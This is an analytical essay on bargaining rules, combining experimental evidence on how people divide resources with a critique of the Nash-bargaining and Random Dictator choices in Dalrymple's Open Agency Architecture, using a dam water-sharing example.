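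*Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) describes 1988 experiments by Roth and colleagues in which two people divided a hundred lottery tickets, and each person's tickets set the chance of winning a personal prize. If a player wants only the prize, that chance can serve as a utility, just as the probability of a good spring can for the fishery. Suppose one prize is £10 and the other £30. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each player 50 tickets, because the size of a prize changes only the scale of that player's utility. For equal expected money, the player with the smaller prize needs 75 tickets. In the experiments, fewer pairs chose equal expected money as the gap between the prizes grew.

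Navarro and Veszteg tested the axioms one by one with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all of them students. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, and they could chat and make any offers they liked. A hen laid one or two eggs, and each egg earned its owner one euro cent or one yen. If the pair didn't agree, each got a fixed number of hens. Both players could see the figures for both farms and calculate what each of them would earn from any division.

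In the first round, every hen laid one egg and each player had a fallback of 30 hens. In Paris, 86 per cent of pairs divided the hens equally, as did 93 per cent in Tokyo. In the second round, one player's hens laid two eggs each. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each player 75 hens, so one would earn 75 and the other 150. The egalitarian rule gives 90 hens to the player with the less productive farm, so that player would earn 90 and the other 120. The most common deal gave the player with the less productive farm 100 hens, so both players earned 100. The other player's expected earnings would have been 150 if a coin toss had decided who dictated the deal and the loser had been guaranteed their fallback.

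This result doesn't strictly refute scale invariance, because the axiom concerns utilities and the experiment changed money. If players care about each other's earnings, doubling one player's eggs does more than rescale that player's utility. Galeotti and colleagues point out that a proper test of a bargaining theory would have to measure the bargainers' preferences and make sure both sides knew them. But the water authority would have the same problem, because the utilities it gets from a verifier would measure how often each party's requirement holds, and not how each party feels about the other's share.

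### When equality costs someone their fallback

In five of the twelve rounds, equal earnings would have left one player with less than they would have earned without a deal. Many pairs agreed on equal earnings anyway, but less often when that player had to give up more. Equal deals made up 32 per cent of agreements when the player would lose 17 per cent of their no-deal earnings, about 19 per cent when the loss was 44 per cent, and none when it was 62 per cent.

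Bargainers also gain less from a strong fallback than Nash's theory predicts. Under the theory, when two people share a fixed sum of money, raising one person's fallback by a pound raises that person's share by 50 pence. Navarro and Veszteg cite earlier work by Anbarci and Feltovich that found an increase of about 35 pence. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), Anbarci and Feltovich call the shortfall a recurring puzzle and study it with players who mostly had to earn their fallbacks.

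Navarro and Veszteg compared all the deals with the predictions of six rules. One of them, deal-me-out, gives both players equal earnings unless that would leave someone below the fallback. In that case, that player gets exactly the fallback and the other keeps the rest. The table shows the five rules that did best on at least one of the two measures.

| Rule | Average distance from the actual deals | Deals that matched the rule |
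|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43% |
| Egalitarian (equal gains) | 15.2 | 24% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 28% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 13% |
| Equal earnings | 20.6 | 46% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the rules often recommend the same deal. Equal earnings matches the most deals exactly but has a poor average, because it is far from the actual deals when the fallbacks are very unequal. The results were much the same in Paris and Tokyo, and in extra sessions with 42 people in each city, where tokens replaced the hens.

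About 14 per cent of pairs failed to agree, although every round had deals that would have left both players better off. In 64 per cent of those pairs, the player with the weaker fallback refused to earn less than the other, even when the other's first offer was better than no deal. The farms at the dam could likewise reject Split, which favours the fishery, and keep the present schedule.

### Equality against the total

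Bargainers who share a fixed sum can split it equally without losing any of it. Galeotti and colleagues studied bargaining in which equality could mean giving up money. They recruited 112 people at the University of East Anglia and gave each pair two minutes to agree on one of two or three contracts. Each participant played 22 games, mostly with different partners, and was paid for three of them. Participants earned £16.15 on average.

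In six of the games, two of the contracts paid one player 120 points and the other 40, and the third paid both players the same. Lowering the equal payment produced these results:

| Each player's points under the equal contract | Chose the equal contract | Chose an unequal contract | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| 70 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| 60 | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| 50 | 46% | 43% | 11% |
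| 40 | 4% | 85% | 11% |
| 30 | 7% | 80% | 13% |

If the players care only about their own points and can't use lotteries, the utilitarian rule picks an unequal contract as soon as the equal payment falls below 80. The Nash solution switches to an unequal contract when the equal payment falls from 70 to 60, because 70 × 70 is more than 120 × 40 but 60 × 60 is less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules keep the equal contract down to 50. The pairs switched gradually, so no single rule describes them all. Galeotti and colleagues suggest that people differ in how much they care about equality and about the total. But nearly everyone dropped the equal contract once it stopped being efficient.

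Pairs also chose equality less often when one player could gain a lot from an unequal contract. The equal contract paid each player 50, while the unequal contracts paid one player 40 and the other more. As the favoured player's payment rose from 70 to 120 and then 240, the share of pairs that chose the equal contract fell from 71 per cent to 46 and then 36. The egalitarian rule would have chosen the equal contract every time.

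When there were two mirror-image unequal contracts, pairs often created their own lottery by playing rock-paper-scissors in the chat for the larger payment, and the losers almost always honoured the result. This lottery gives each player 80 points on average. If utility is proportional to points, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would all choose it over a certain 70 each. Yet when a contract paying 70 each was available, 83 per cent of pairs took it. They may have disliked the risk or the unequal result, and we can't tell which from the deals alone. Either motive would be a reason to expect resistance if the authority proposed a lottery between Split and Release.

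Experimental evidence on contraction independence is mixed. Nydegger and Owen had pairs divide a dollar, then ruled out any deal that gave one particular player more than 60 cents. Pairs split the dollar equally with and without the limit, as the axiom requires. Navarro and Veszteg removed options by taxing one player's earnings above a certain level, and also found no general effect on deals that the tax left available. Galeotti and colleagues removed one of two unequal contracts. When pairs could choose 50 each, (40, 70) or (70, 40), 71 per cent chose equality. When (70, 40) was removed, 61 per cent did. Across all such comparisons, the average share choosing equality fell from 40 to 35 per cent, a small effect at the edge of statistical significance.

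The difference probably comes from how obvious the equal deal was. In the dollar game, the equal deal also maximised the total, so nothing competed with it. In the contract games, it appealed to people partly because it lay between two extremes, and that appeal weakened when one extreme disappeared. Luce and Raiffa predicted this kind of shift when they objected to the axiom.

### Needs and tastes

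People who divide things between strangers have no fallback or share of their own at stake. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked young men and women how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. Both care only about the vitamin, and they can't trade afterwards. Respondents chose the division they considered most just from a list of five.

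Smith should clearly get the avocados, so the dispute is over the grapefruit. The egalitarian rule gives Jones 8 and Smith 4, so each gets 800 milligrams. If both get nothing without an agreement, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same split. The utilitarian rule gives Jones all 12, and so does the Nash solution, because the product of their amounts is then 1,200 × 600, which is more than 800 × 800.

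The researchers then gave new groups of respondents versions in which Smith absorbs less. In two other versions, the numbers stood for tastes. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and nothing for avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either fruit in one version and 20 cents in the other. The table shows how many respondents chose each rule's division.

| What the numbers mean | Smith's figure | Respondents | Egalitarian | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Utilitarian and Nash |
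|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 50 | 163 | 82% | 82% | 2% |
| Needs | 20 | 146 | 82% | 7% | 3% |
| Needs | 9.1 | 52 | 38% | 6% | 12% |
| Tastes | 50 | 122 | 28% | 28% | 35% |
| Tastes | 20 | 102 | 6% | 28% | 47% |

Lowering Smith's figure from 50 to 20 multiplies Smith's utility by a constant, so a scale-invariant rule must leave the division unchanged. When the numbers stood for needs, most observers instead moved four grapefruit from Jones to Smith. When the numbers stood for tastes, very few thought Smith deserved compensation for caring less about fruit. Two groups of professional economists and economics graduate students, one in the United States and one in Israel, answered the first question almost exactly as the other observers had.

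Support for the egalitarian division fell when Smith got only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit. The division would then have given Jones only 2 grapefruit, and 62 per cent of respondents chose something else. The most popular alternative gave each of them 6 grapefruit, with all the avocados still going to Smith. The respondents seem to have wanted to help the person in greater need up to some limit, but none of the four rules includes such a limit. The students who preferred a guaranteed floor behind the veil of ignorance had a similar attitude.

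The four rules must treat the two stories alike because they use only utilities, which are the same in both. Yaari and Bar-Hillel call this a major shortcoming. Labeling each claim as a need or a taste would address it, but they doubt that anyone can do so reliably, and give the example of a sculptor whose art requires expensive materials. At the dam, the town's drinking water is clearly a need and the rowing club's quiet Sundays are clearly a taste. The farms' water is harder to classify, since a failed summer crop could bankrupt one family and only reduce another's profit.

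Yaari and Bar-Hillel also describe a version where only beliefs differ. Jones thinks that grapefruit contain 100 milligrams of the vitamin and avocados none, Smith thinks that both contain 50, and nobody knows who is right. One argument for giving each man 6 of each fruit is that the true figures are the same for both. The objection is that both men would rather trade, so somebody would have to stop them. The same question arises when parties bring different world models to a verifier, and Critch's result that an efficient policy must use each party's own beliefs supports allowing the trade.

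### The product against the sum

The vitamin question can't distinguish the Nash solution from the utilitarian rule, because both give Jones all the grapefruit. *Intuitions of Compromise* reports a study designed to distinguish them. American adults recruited online imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals. Each proposal would help three equally large groups by different amounts, for example by shortening the wait for an appointment or adding years of life. Participants chose the "best compromise".

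In one scenario, a proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two. Another cuts it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum (203 versus 153), but the second has a much larger product. Some participants saw only the numbers, while others also saw charts. One chart showed each proposal as bars whose total area was the sum, and another showed it as a box whose volume was the product. Each condition had 102 participants and produced 216 answers in cases where the proposal with the larger sum had the smaller product.

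| What participants saw | Chose the larger product | Chose the larger sum |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% |

With three proposals, participants choosing at random would pick each rule's proposal 33 per cent of the time. Participants chose the product's proposal more often than the sum's, even when the chart drew attention to the sum. The result without charts is less reliable, because when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent of participants without charts chose it.

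Every outcome in the main set of scenarios is 1, 51 or 101. With three equal groups, the sum and the product therefore favor different proposals only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, and the other gives every group 51. The egalitarian rule also chooses the second proposal, because its worst-off group gets more. Participants may have been avoiding a proposal that left one group with almost nothing, without caring about products.

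The researchers report that participants also preferred the Nash choice to the one picked by a rule that maximises the smallest outcome, and to the one picked by a sum with a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty. But in the main set, the proposal with the largest product always has the highest minimum outcome or ties for it, so that set can't show people choosing a larger product over a better outcome for the worst-off group. A second set, with outcomes drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101, can show this, but its participants had no charts. In the vitamin question the two aims conflict directly, and people chose 800 milligrams each over a division with a larger product. Together, the two studies are better evidence that people dislike leaving anyone far behind than that they favour multiplying outcomes.

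Other evidence weighs against a strict egalitarian reading. In experiments by Bruner cited in *Intuitions of Compromise*, participants preferred the largest total to the best result for the worst-off. The paper also cites a 1993 study by Binmore and colleagues, which found it harder to push participants towards the sum than towards the Nash product. The paper's researchers knew of no other earlier study that compared people's responses to the two.

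The researchers gave the same scenarios to language models, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of charts. A 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the larger product over the larger sum even more often than people did. Yet when the two rules agreed in the main set, it chose their common answer more often than chance in only one of the four conditions. It did better in the second set, and smaller models did worse throughout. These models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how current systems would advise a water authority. Testing cases where the rules agree is still a useful check, because a model that favours the Nash choice where they conflict but misses the answer they share isn't reliably following either rule.

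The choice between the sum and the product may also matter less often than the theory suggests. When the researchers applied both rules to existing data, the rules gave different answers in 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine project, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare, and in 3 of 291 cases from another data set. With randomly generated outcomes, the answers differed about 17 per cent of the time. The researchers call these figures rough because they depend heavily on how the numbers are distributed.

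### From chickens to dams

All the bargaining experiments involved two people and small sums. The average participant in Paris earned about €18, including €7 for showing up. Navarro and Veszteg found that players stopped accepting equality when it meant giving up more than about half their fallback. A commercial fishery with a strong legal claim to the river might give up far less than a student with 90 hypothetical hens. The fishery's negotiator also answers to its members, while the participants bargained only for themselves.

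The vignettes had at most three groups, and the groups in *Intuitions of Compromise* were always the same size. They therefore provide no evidence about disputes between ninety-nine parties and one, where the Nash and egalitarian rules differ most. Someone who prefers $51 for everyone to $101 for two groups out of three may still object to a coin toss that gives one party the same chance as the other ninety-nine. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also set aside differences in effort, rights and prior claims, though farms that have drawn on the reservoir for a century would surely assert a prior claim to it.

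For safety specifications, the largest gap in this evidence is how people judge risk. The outcomes in these vignettes were certain, and the lotteries in the bargaining games only decided who got a few pounds. Nobody had to weigh a small risk of a fatal flood against a nuisance to a rowing club. We would have to ask people about such cases to learn whether they would insist on the verifier's hard constraints or accept a tiny risk for a large benefit, as they do when they drive.

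### Whether popularity is a reason

Yaari and Bar-Hillel argue that a theory of justice must be tested against evidence like any other theory, and that people's moral judgements are that evidence. On this view, anyone who would give Jones all the grapefruit must explain why only 2 per cent of respondents agree. Acceptance also matters in practice, whether or not the judgements are right. The players who walked away from profitable deals in Paris and Tokyo left both sides poorer, and a farm association that feels cheated can go to court or sabotage a gate.

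However, popular judgements change with things that seem to have no bearing on justice. Showing people a chart raised support for the Nash choice from 54 per cent to as much as 76. An authority that followed people's sense of compromise would also be easy to manipulate, because the fishery could make its preferred policy look moderate by adding a more extreme one to the list. And the approval of onlookers is not consent from whoever loses. If most of the country thinks the farms should give up their water, the farms still deserve a reason beyond the size of the majority.

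Yaari and Bar-Hillel accept that a good enough theory should eventually override some conflicting judgements, but in 1984 they thought the subject was still far from that point. Until then, a reasonable test is whether people can defend a judgement once they see what caused it. Respondents who gave Smith more fruit for a medical need than for a mild liking could point to the difference between illness and disappointment. A bargainer who prefers the equal contract only when the screen also shows a third contract, which nobody signs, would probably struggle to defend that preference.

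## Why did Open Agency Architecture favour Nash bargaining, and do the reasons hold?

The Open Agency Architecture is Dalrymple's plan for a powerful AI system whose stakeholders would settle its behaviour through a formal bargain. He left the bargaining rule open in the first draft, then eight months later proposed the Nash solution with the Random Dictator baseline, a fallback in which one party, drawn by lot, gets its favourite policy. He and his collaborators gave few reasons for either choice, so most of the case for both has to come from bargaining theory.

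### From an unnamed solver to a named rule

Dalrymple, writing as davidad, published the first draft in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI system strong enough to end the period in which some developer could cause a catastrophe with AI, without creating worse risks. AI services would help stakeholders write their preferences in a formal language, and training would produce policies suited to different weightings of those preferences. A "bargaining solver" would then calculate what each policy was worth to each stakeholder and select an efficient bargaining solution, taking any random numbers from a public source that anyone could check. Dalrymple did not say which solution he meant, or why the parties should bargain instead of adding up their scores.

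The stakeholders would then vote on whether to deploy the result. If they rejected it, the world would carry on as before, so the status quo is the actual outcome of disagreement. It also matters whether the vote comes before or after any lottery is drawn. Suppose ninety-nine parties oppose one, and a lottery that gives the lone party's policy a 1 per cent chance happens to select it. If the vote came after the draw, the ninety-nine would reject that policy, so the lone party's chance would be worthless.

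Kolly and Segerie described the solver in equally general terms when they explained the plan in April 2023. Dalrymple supplied much of their annex, where he gave a political argument for bargaining but none for a particular rule. He expected governments and companies to be more willing to join a coalition instead of racing each other if they could see that it would leave everyone better off than the status quo.

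*Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*, released by the AI Objectives Institute in May 2023, proposed trying the architecture on ordinary decisions such as dividing a budget or running a power grid. It called automated Nash bargaining "a promising approach" but did not compare it with any other rule. Dalrymple, who wrote the roadmap with Segerie and two others, had already written code for two parties that used Random Dictator as the disagreement point. The group wanted to extend that code because the problem was well defined.

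The only reason that concerns fairness appears in Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (August 2023). The last of its thirteen problems is an ethical duty to propose plans that come as close as possible to fair improvements for all citizens. Dalrymple proposes accepting different models and specifications from all stakeholders and searching for the Nash solution relative to Random Dictator, "which balances fairness and Pareto-optimality". *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) still sorts research agendas by the problems on this list.

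### What the baseline does at the dam

In the dry climate, the fishery's favourite policy is Release and the farms' favourite is Store. A fair draw between the two parties gives the fishery 0.5 and the farms 0.3. Split improves on the draw, because it gives the farms 0.4 and the fishery still gets 0.5. Across the efficient outcomes that give neither party less than the draw does, the fishery's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.625 as the farms' falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

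The Nash solution is the middle of that range, a lottery that picks Split with probability 7/8 and Release with probability 1/8. It gives the fishery 0.5625 and the farms 0.35, whereas a fallback of 0 for both led to Split with certainty. The farms do worse under the changed fallback because, even as dictators, they could meet their requirement only 60 per cent of the time, while the fishery could always meet its own.

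| Rule | Fallback of 0 for both | Random Dictator fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.5625, 0.35) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.571, 0.343) | (0.5625, 0.35) |
| Egalitarian | (0.429, 0.429) | (0.556, 0.356) |
| Utilitarian, with nobody below the fallback | (1, 0) | (0.625, 0.3) |

Three of the four rules now give almost the same result, so parties who accept the baseline have settled most of their dispute before they choose between Nash and the other rules.

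Using Random Dictator as the fallback also removes one of the Nash solution's advantages. If the fallback is fixed, banning a policy that wasn't chosen doesn't change the outcome. Random Dictator depends on each party's favourite policy, so banning a favourite can change the fallback, and therefore the outcome, even if that favourite wasn't chosen.

| Change in the available policies | Nash outcome, fallback of 0 | Nash outcome, Random Dictator fallback |
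|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.5625, 0.35) |
| Ban on Release | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.25, 0.5) |
| Discovery of Timed | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.65, 0.356) |

After the ban on Release, the fishery's favourite is Split. The draw between Split and Store is already efficient, so the parties stay there and the fishery loses more than half of what it had. Even a partial ban has a large effect. If a regulator caps the probability of Release at one in five, the outcome moves to (0.325, 0.47), although the old lottery is still available. The verifier would therefore have to settle whether Release is safe before anyone could calculate the bargain. With a fixed fallback, this would be unnecessary.

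With the baseline, the farms' probability rises slightly instead of falling when engineers discover Timed, because the draw guarantees them 0.3 and they share in what the new policy adds.

### Computing the bargain in two stages

A bargaining solver has to find the best lottery over policies as well as the best policy. The AI Objectives Institute's roadmap does this in two stages. A search first lists all the efficient policies, or a representative sample of them. A second program then chooses the policies' probabilities to maximize the product of gains.

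For the dam, let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities of Release, Split and Store. Maximising the product is the same as maximising its logarithm,

ln(q₁ + 0.5q₂ − d₁) + ln(0.4q₂ + 0.6q₃ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the fallbacks. This function is concave, which means that it has no false peaks, so a program that keeps climbing will reach the best lottery. The number of variables equals the number of listed policies, however many parties there are.

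A regulator can check the answer without rerunning the search, using the same kind of weights that tested new policies against Split, 1 divided by each party's gain. With the Random Dictator fallback, the lottery's gains are 0.0625 for the fishery and 0.05 for the farms, so the weights are 16 and 20. Release gives the fishery a gain of 0.5 and the farms a loss of 0.3, so its weighted total is 16 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.3 = 2. Split also totals 2, and Store totals −2. The lottery is correct because no total exceeds 2, the number of parties.

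This makes the Nash solution practical, but it isn't a reason to prefer Nash to the other three rules. With lotteries and a fixed list of policies, those rules lead to linear programs, which are at least as easy to solve. The search for policies takes the most computation, and every rule that needs the efficient set requires it. If the search finds only Release and Store and misses Split, all four rules start from a worse list.

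The second stage also scores a lottery by averaging its policies' scores, which is exact for ordinary probabilities. But the guarantees in Dalrymple's plan hold under a whole set of world models, and a lottery's guarantee can be higher than the average of its policies' guarantees. The program would then underestimate some lotteries unless the verifier checked them directly.

### Testing the reasons

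The Nash solution is always Pareto-optimal, so "balances fairness and Pareto-optimality" is an odd description of it. The phrase better fits the combination of Random Dictator, which treats the parties equally but wastes possible gains, and a bargaining rule that recovers them. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would recover those gains just as well, and in the dam example it reaches the same point.

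Dalrymple also wanted the improvements to be fair both by each citizen's own standards and "from a depersonalized well-being perspective". The Nash solution serves the first aim, since it uses each party's own utilities. The second requires judging whether one person's loss is greater than another's gain, which the Nash solution can't do because it ignores the scale of each party's utilities.

Dalrymple's political argument concerns the fallback more than the bargaining rule. Suppose two companies are racing to build a powerful system. Each values its own favourite outcome at 1 and a rival's victory or a catastrophe at 0. The leader expects to win with probability 0.7, and if it wins, a catastrophe follows with probability c, so racing is worth 0.7 × (1 − c) to it. A lottery that gives each company an equal chance of its favourite outcome is worth 0.5. The leader therefore prefers the lottery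 only if c is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Dalrymple acknowledged that his argument relies on decision-makers believing that the chance of catastrophe is "nontrivial" even if they win. Gains from trade would lower the required probability of catastrophe, but a leader who thinks its own system is safe would still refuse. To attract that leader, the bargain would have to use its expected value from racing as the fallback, which rewards whoever is ahead.

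Theory gives two further reasons, which the Open Agency Architecture documents don't state. One is that nobody has to compare the parties' utilities. The roadmap suggests a screen on which each participant ranks possible decisions on a line from worst to best, adjusting sliders for the features that matter to them. These lines have no common unit, but the Nash solution doesn't need one. The baseline doesn't either, because a party's favourite policy stays the same when its scale is stretched. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same advantage.

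The other reason is that the Nash solution gives like-minded groups influence in proportion to their size. With ninety-nine parties against one, however, the Random Dictator baseline already gives the lone party the same 0.01 share. No lottery is better for both sides than this random draw, so the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would also leave the share at 0.01. Proportionality is therefore a weak reason to prefer Nash over these rules. The Nash solution keeps an advantage when the random draw is inefficient and the parties must decide how to divide the gains from improving on it.

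The plan's shutdown timer makes the lotteries easier to defend. Dalrymple wanted each policy to expire so that stakeholders could change course. If the parties drew again every year, a one-in-eight chance of Release would mean Release in roughly one year out of eight, and the farms would not have to risk everything on a single draw. But in his first draft he suggested that the main policy might run for decades, in which case the farms would still face that risk.

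### Parties who want others harmed

Thomas Cederborg objected in a comment on Dalrymple's list that some people consider it a moral duty to hurt heretics as much as possible. If such a person might be drawn as dictator, everyone else would risk being tormented by an AI system that is very good at it. They would accept terrible terms to avoid that risk, so a tiny number of fanatics could dominate the outcome.

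A small example shows how strong the effect is under the Nash solution. A hundred people with equal weight live around the dam. Ninety-nine of them value the authority's normal policy at 1 and the present schedule at 0. The other is a zealot who values the normal policy at 0 and a policy called Punish at 1. Under Punish, the AI torments his neighbours, which is worth −L to each of them. Under a third policy, Obey, the AI spares the neighbours but runs everything by the zealot's rules, which is worth 0.5 to him and 0 to them.

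The draw gives Punish a 1 per cent chance, so each neighbour's fallback is 0.99 − 0.01L and the zealot's is 0.01. The Nash solution is a lottery between the normal policy and Obey.

| How bad Punish is for each neighbour (L) | Probability of Obey |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 5,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

If the present schedule were the fallback, Obey would get a probability of 1 per cent for every value of L in the table. Nobody ever runs Punish, but the possibility of it lowers the neighbours' fallback so far that losing all their normal benefits reduces their gain over that fallback by only a small percentage.

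So Cederborg is right about the mechanism, but under the Nash solution one person in a hundred takes everything only if the harm is at least about 9,800 times the value of the normal policy. That threshold grows roughly with the inverse square of the fanatics' share of the population, so it is about 80 if they are one in ten and about a million if they are one in a thousand. Cederborg would reply that endless torment by a powerful AI could be that bad. Whether utilities can get that large depends on how the parties write them. Elsewhere on his list, Dalrymple recommends a performance measure that is bounded above and below, or one that only records whether a catastrophe happened. If each neighbour only reports whether a requirement holds, Punish scores the same 0 as the present schedule and the zealot gains almost no leverage. The drawback is that a bad harvest and a massacre would also get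 the same score.

A party that is not a fanatic can still use this leverage by pretending to be one. The farms rate Spill, the faulty policy, at −0.6. If the fishery falsely claimed that Spill was its favourite, the farms' fallback would fall from 0.3 to 0, the Nash solution would move to (0.75, 0.2), and the fishery would gain almost 0.19. With a fixed fallback, the same lie would gain it nothing.

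### When no improvement pleases everyone

Dalrymple replied to Cederborg that the dictator could choose only among outcomes that leave everybody at least as well off as in a world without superintelligence. Punish and Spill would then be unavailable, so the zealot's threat and the fishery's lie would both fail.

This version keeps two fallbacks. Suppose that without the AI, the present schedule would meet the fishery's requirement one year in four. If the farms were dictator, they could then no longer choose Store, and their best option would give the fishery 0.25 and themselves 0.5. The draw would be worth 0.625 to the fishery and 0.25 to the farms, and the Nash solution would give them 0.656 and 0.275.

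Cederborg replied that there may be no such improvements to choose from. He imagined two people, Gregg and Jeff, who each think an AI system that fails to punish heretics is worse than no AI system. They disagree about who the heretics are, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Any system that makes anyone's life better is therefore unacceptable to Gregg or Jeff. Two such people in a population of billions are enough to block the system.

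Two parties can still reach agreement if their hostility is milder. Suppose the fishery's utility is its own gain minus s times the farms' gain, and the farms' utility is their own gain minus t times the fishery's. Some division makes both better off exactly when s × t is less than 1. If each party resents the other's water half as much as it values its own, they can still share the dam. Gregg and Jeff are beyond this limit because, as Cederborg states, no payment would change their minds.

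In a large population, small resentments can add up to the same result. If each of a thousand residents counted every unit gained by someone else as a loss of 1/999 of a unit to themselves, no set of gains would leave them all better off. This shows a risk in the method, though it isn't a forecast, since few people resent strangers in this additive way. It is a good reason to ask what kinds of preference a specification should be allowed to express.

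Leaving out the people who can't agree causes a different problem, because the bargain can then harm people who had no part in it. Cederborg considers a bargain between Bob, who wants to hurt the half of humanity he regards as heretics, and Dave, who only wants people's lives to go well on average. Both might accept an arrangement in which, say, the heretics lose 4 each and everyone else gains 10 each, since the heretics suffer and the average rises by 3.

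As a remedy, Cederborg proposes giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the system adopts. He considers this necessary for safety but admits that it is still poorly specified. The condition could rule out spite without settling the dispute over the dam, because many ordinary preferences affect others only indirectly. The farms want water and don't want to harm the fish, but giving the farms more water leaves less for the fishery.

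The Open Agency Architecture already contains something similar, although Dalrymple did not use it in his reply. He wanted to express most requirements as limits on crossing boundaries, such as the boundary around a person's body. A party that may only demand protection for its own boundary cannot ask for someone else to be hurt. But some requirements would still have to describe the system's goal, and a hostile party could try to write its wishes into those.

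### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Fanatics want to do harm, but other parties may threaten it only to get a better deal. Suppose again that the present schedule meets the fishery's requirement one year in four. With that schedule as the fallback, the Nash solution gives the fishery 0.625 and the farms 0.3. If the farms threaten to pollute the river unless they get a deal, the fishery's fallback drops to 0. The Nash solution becomes Split, and the farms gain 0.1 without polluting the river.

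The original Random Dictator baseline ignores what the parties would do without a deal, so this threat doesn't affect it. Dalrymple's amended version is vulnerable because it starts from the world without the AI, which the farms can make worse. Their threat would raise their own result from 0.275 to 0.35. The authority therefore has to choose between a baseline that rewards hostile wishes and one that rewards sabotage, unless it estimates the river's condition without threats and uses that as the fallback.

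Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* looks for a general fix. It starts from a bargaining rule for parties who can pay each other, in which each side picks a fallback strategy and the two then split the surplus equally. Each side does best by picking the strategy that maximizes the difference between its own payoff and its opponent's. This rewards finding new ways to harm an opponent. If you gain access to an action that you don't care about, but that your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500.

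Diffractor traces the fault to an axiom that having more available actions never lowers a party's payoff. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel can expect the other to swerve. A driver who is able to swerve can't expect this, so the extra option can lower their payoff. It may be sensible to give way to someone who has no choice but not to someone who chooses to threaten us.

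Diffractor instead requires a fallback that the parties would stick to if talks failed. Such a fallback is a correlated equilibrium, meaning a joint plan, possibly guided by a shared random signal, that neither party would gain by abandoning alone. If the farms would be fined for polluting the river, they would not pollute it after talks failed, so the threat no longer counts and the fishery's fallback stays at 0.25.

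Diffractor presents this as a promising direction, not a solution. There may be many such equilibria and no principled way to choose between them. For example, if the farms lose nothing by polluting, then polluting and not polluting are both possible fallbacks. With more than two parties, a coalition's strength also depends on whether the others cooperate or fight among themselves. Commenters added that a party might make its threats credible by committing to carry them out. Using an equilibrium as the fallback also doesn't help against the zealot, since he really would punish his neighbours if the talks failed.

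The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies conflict involving AI systems, works on limiting the damage when bargaining fails. The main idea in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* is that parties should make conflict less harmful but bargain as though it were just as harmful as before. The farms and the fishery might agree that if the talks collapse, the farms will close an intake for a day instead of polluting the river, and that neither side will change its negotiating position because of this. Both are safer however they negotiate, and they don't first have to agree on what is fair.

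According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), parties that are sufficiently transparent to one another plausibly each have an individual incentive to adopt a strategy that, if all adopt it, guarantees everyone at least the outcome of their least preferred trade. The fishery's least preferred efficient agreement is Store, which is worth 0 to it. The guarantee would therefore protect the fishery against a polluted river but not secure it any water, so the authority would still need a rule for sharing.

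### A bargain in place of an alignment target

Kolly and Segerie's objection applies whichever baseline the parties choose. Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI system an objective that captures what people want, and the Open Agency Architecture uses a negotiated settlement in place of such an objective. Kolly and Segerie ask who would negotiate it, listing countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies, generations and people not yet born as candidates. They also ask how these parties would be represented and weighted, and how anyone would measure their gains and losses. They hope that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first, but are unsure whether the method would be robust.

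*Gaia Network* (2023), a proposal that builds on the architecture, argues that only plans which define the AI's objective through negotiation and model-based decisions have a chance of being feasible. The proposal may be right that no government would accept an objective that a laboratory wrote alone. A bargain would then be necessary, but its result could still be bad, because the negotiators could agree on a policy that ruins people who were left out of the negotiation.

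The Random Dictator baseline makes the dispute over weights matter more. With a fallback of 0, doubling the farms' weight relative to the fishery's changed nothing, because the outcome stayed at Split. With the Random Dictator baseline, the weights count twice, once in the draw and once as powers in the product. If the farms have two-thirds of the weight, the draw gives the fishery 0.333 and the farms 0.4, and the weighted Nash solution gives them 0.389 and 0.444. The farms get over 0.09 more than they would with equal weights. A party would therefore have good reason to try to influence the weights before the solver runs.

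Dalrymple conceded in the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation that his approach requires "something substantive about who gets to be high-bargaining-power stakeholders". He suggested citizens' assemblies and elected representatives, which could set the weights legitimately but would need their own rule for doing so. Neither the Nash solution nor a random draw determines whom to include.

### What became of the proposal

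ARIA dropped the commitment to Nash bargaining in its October 2024 call for proposals and named no preferred rule or fallback. That neutrality suits a funder, and it also fits the evidence, since Dalrymple had not compared Nash with the alternatives in the architecture's main documents. He had already marked his first draft as largely outdated in March 2024.
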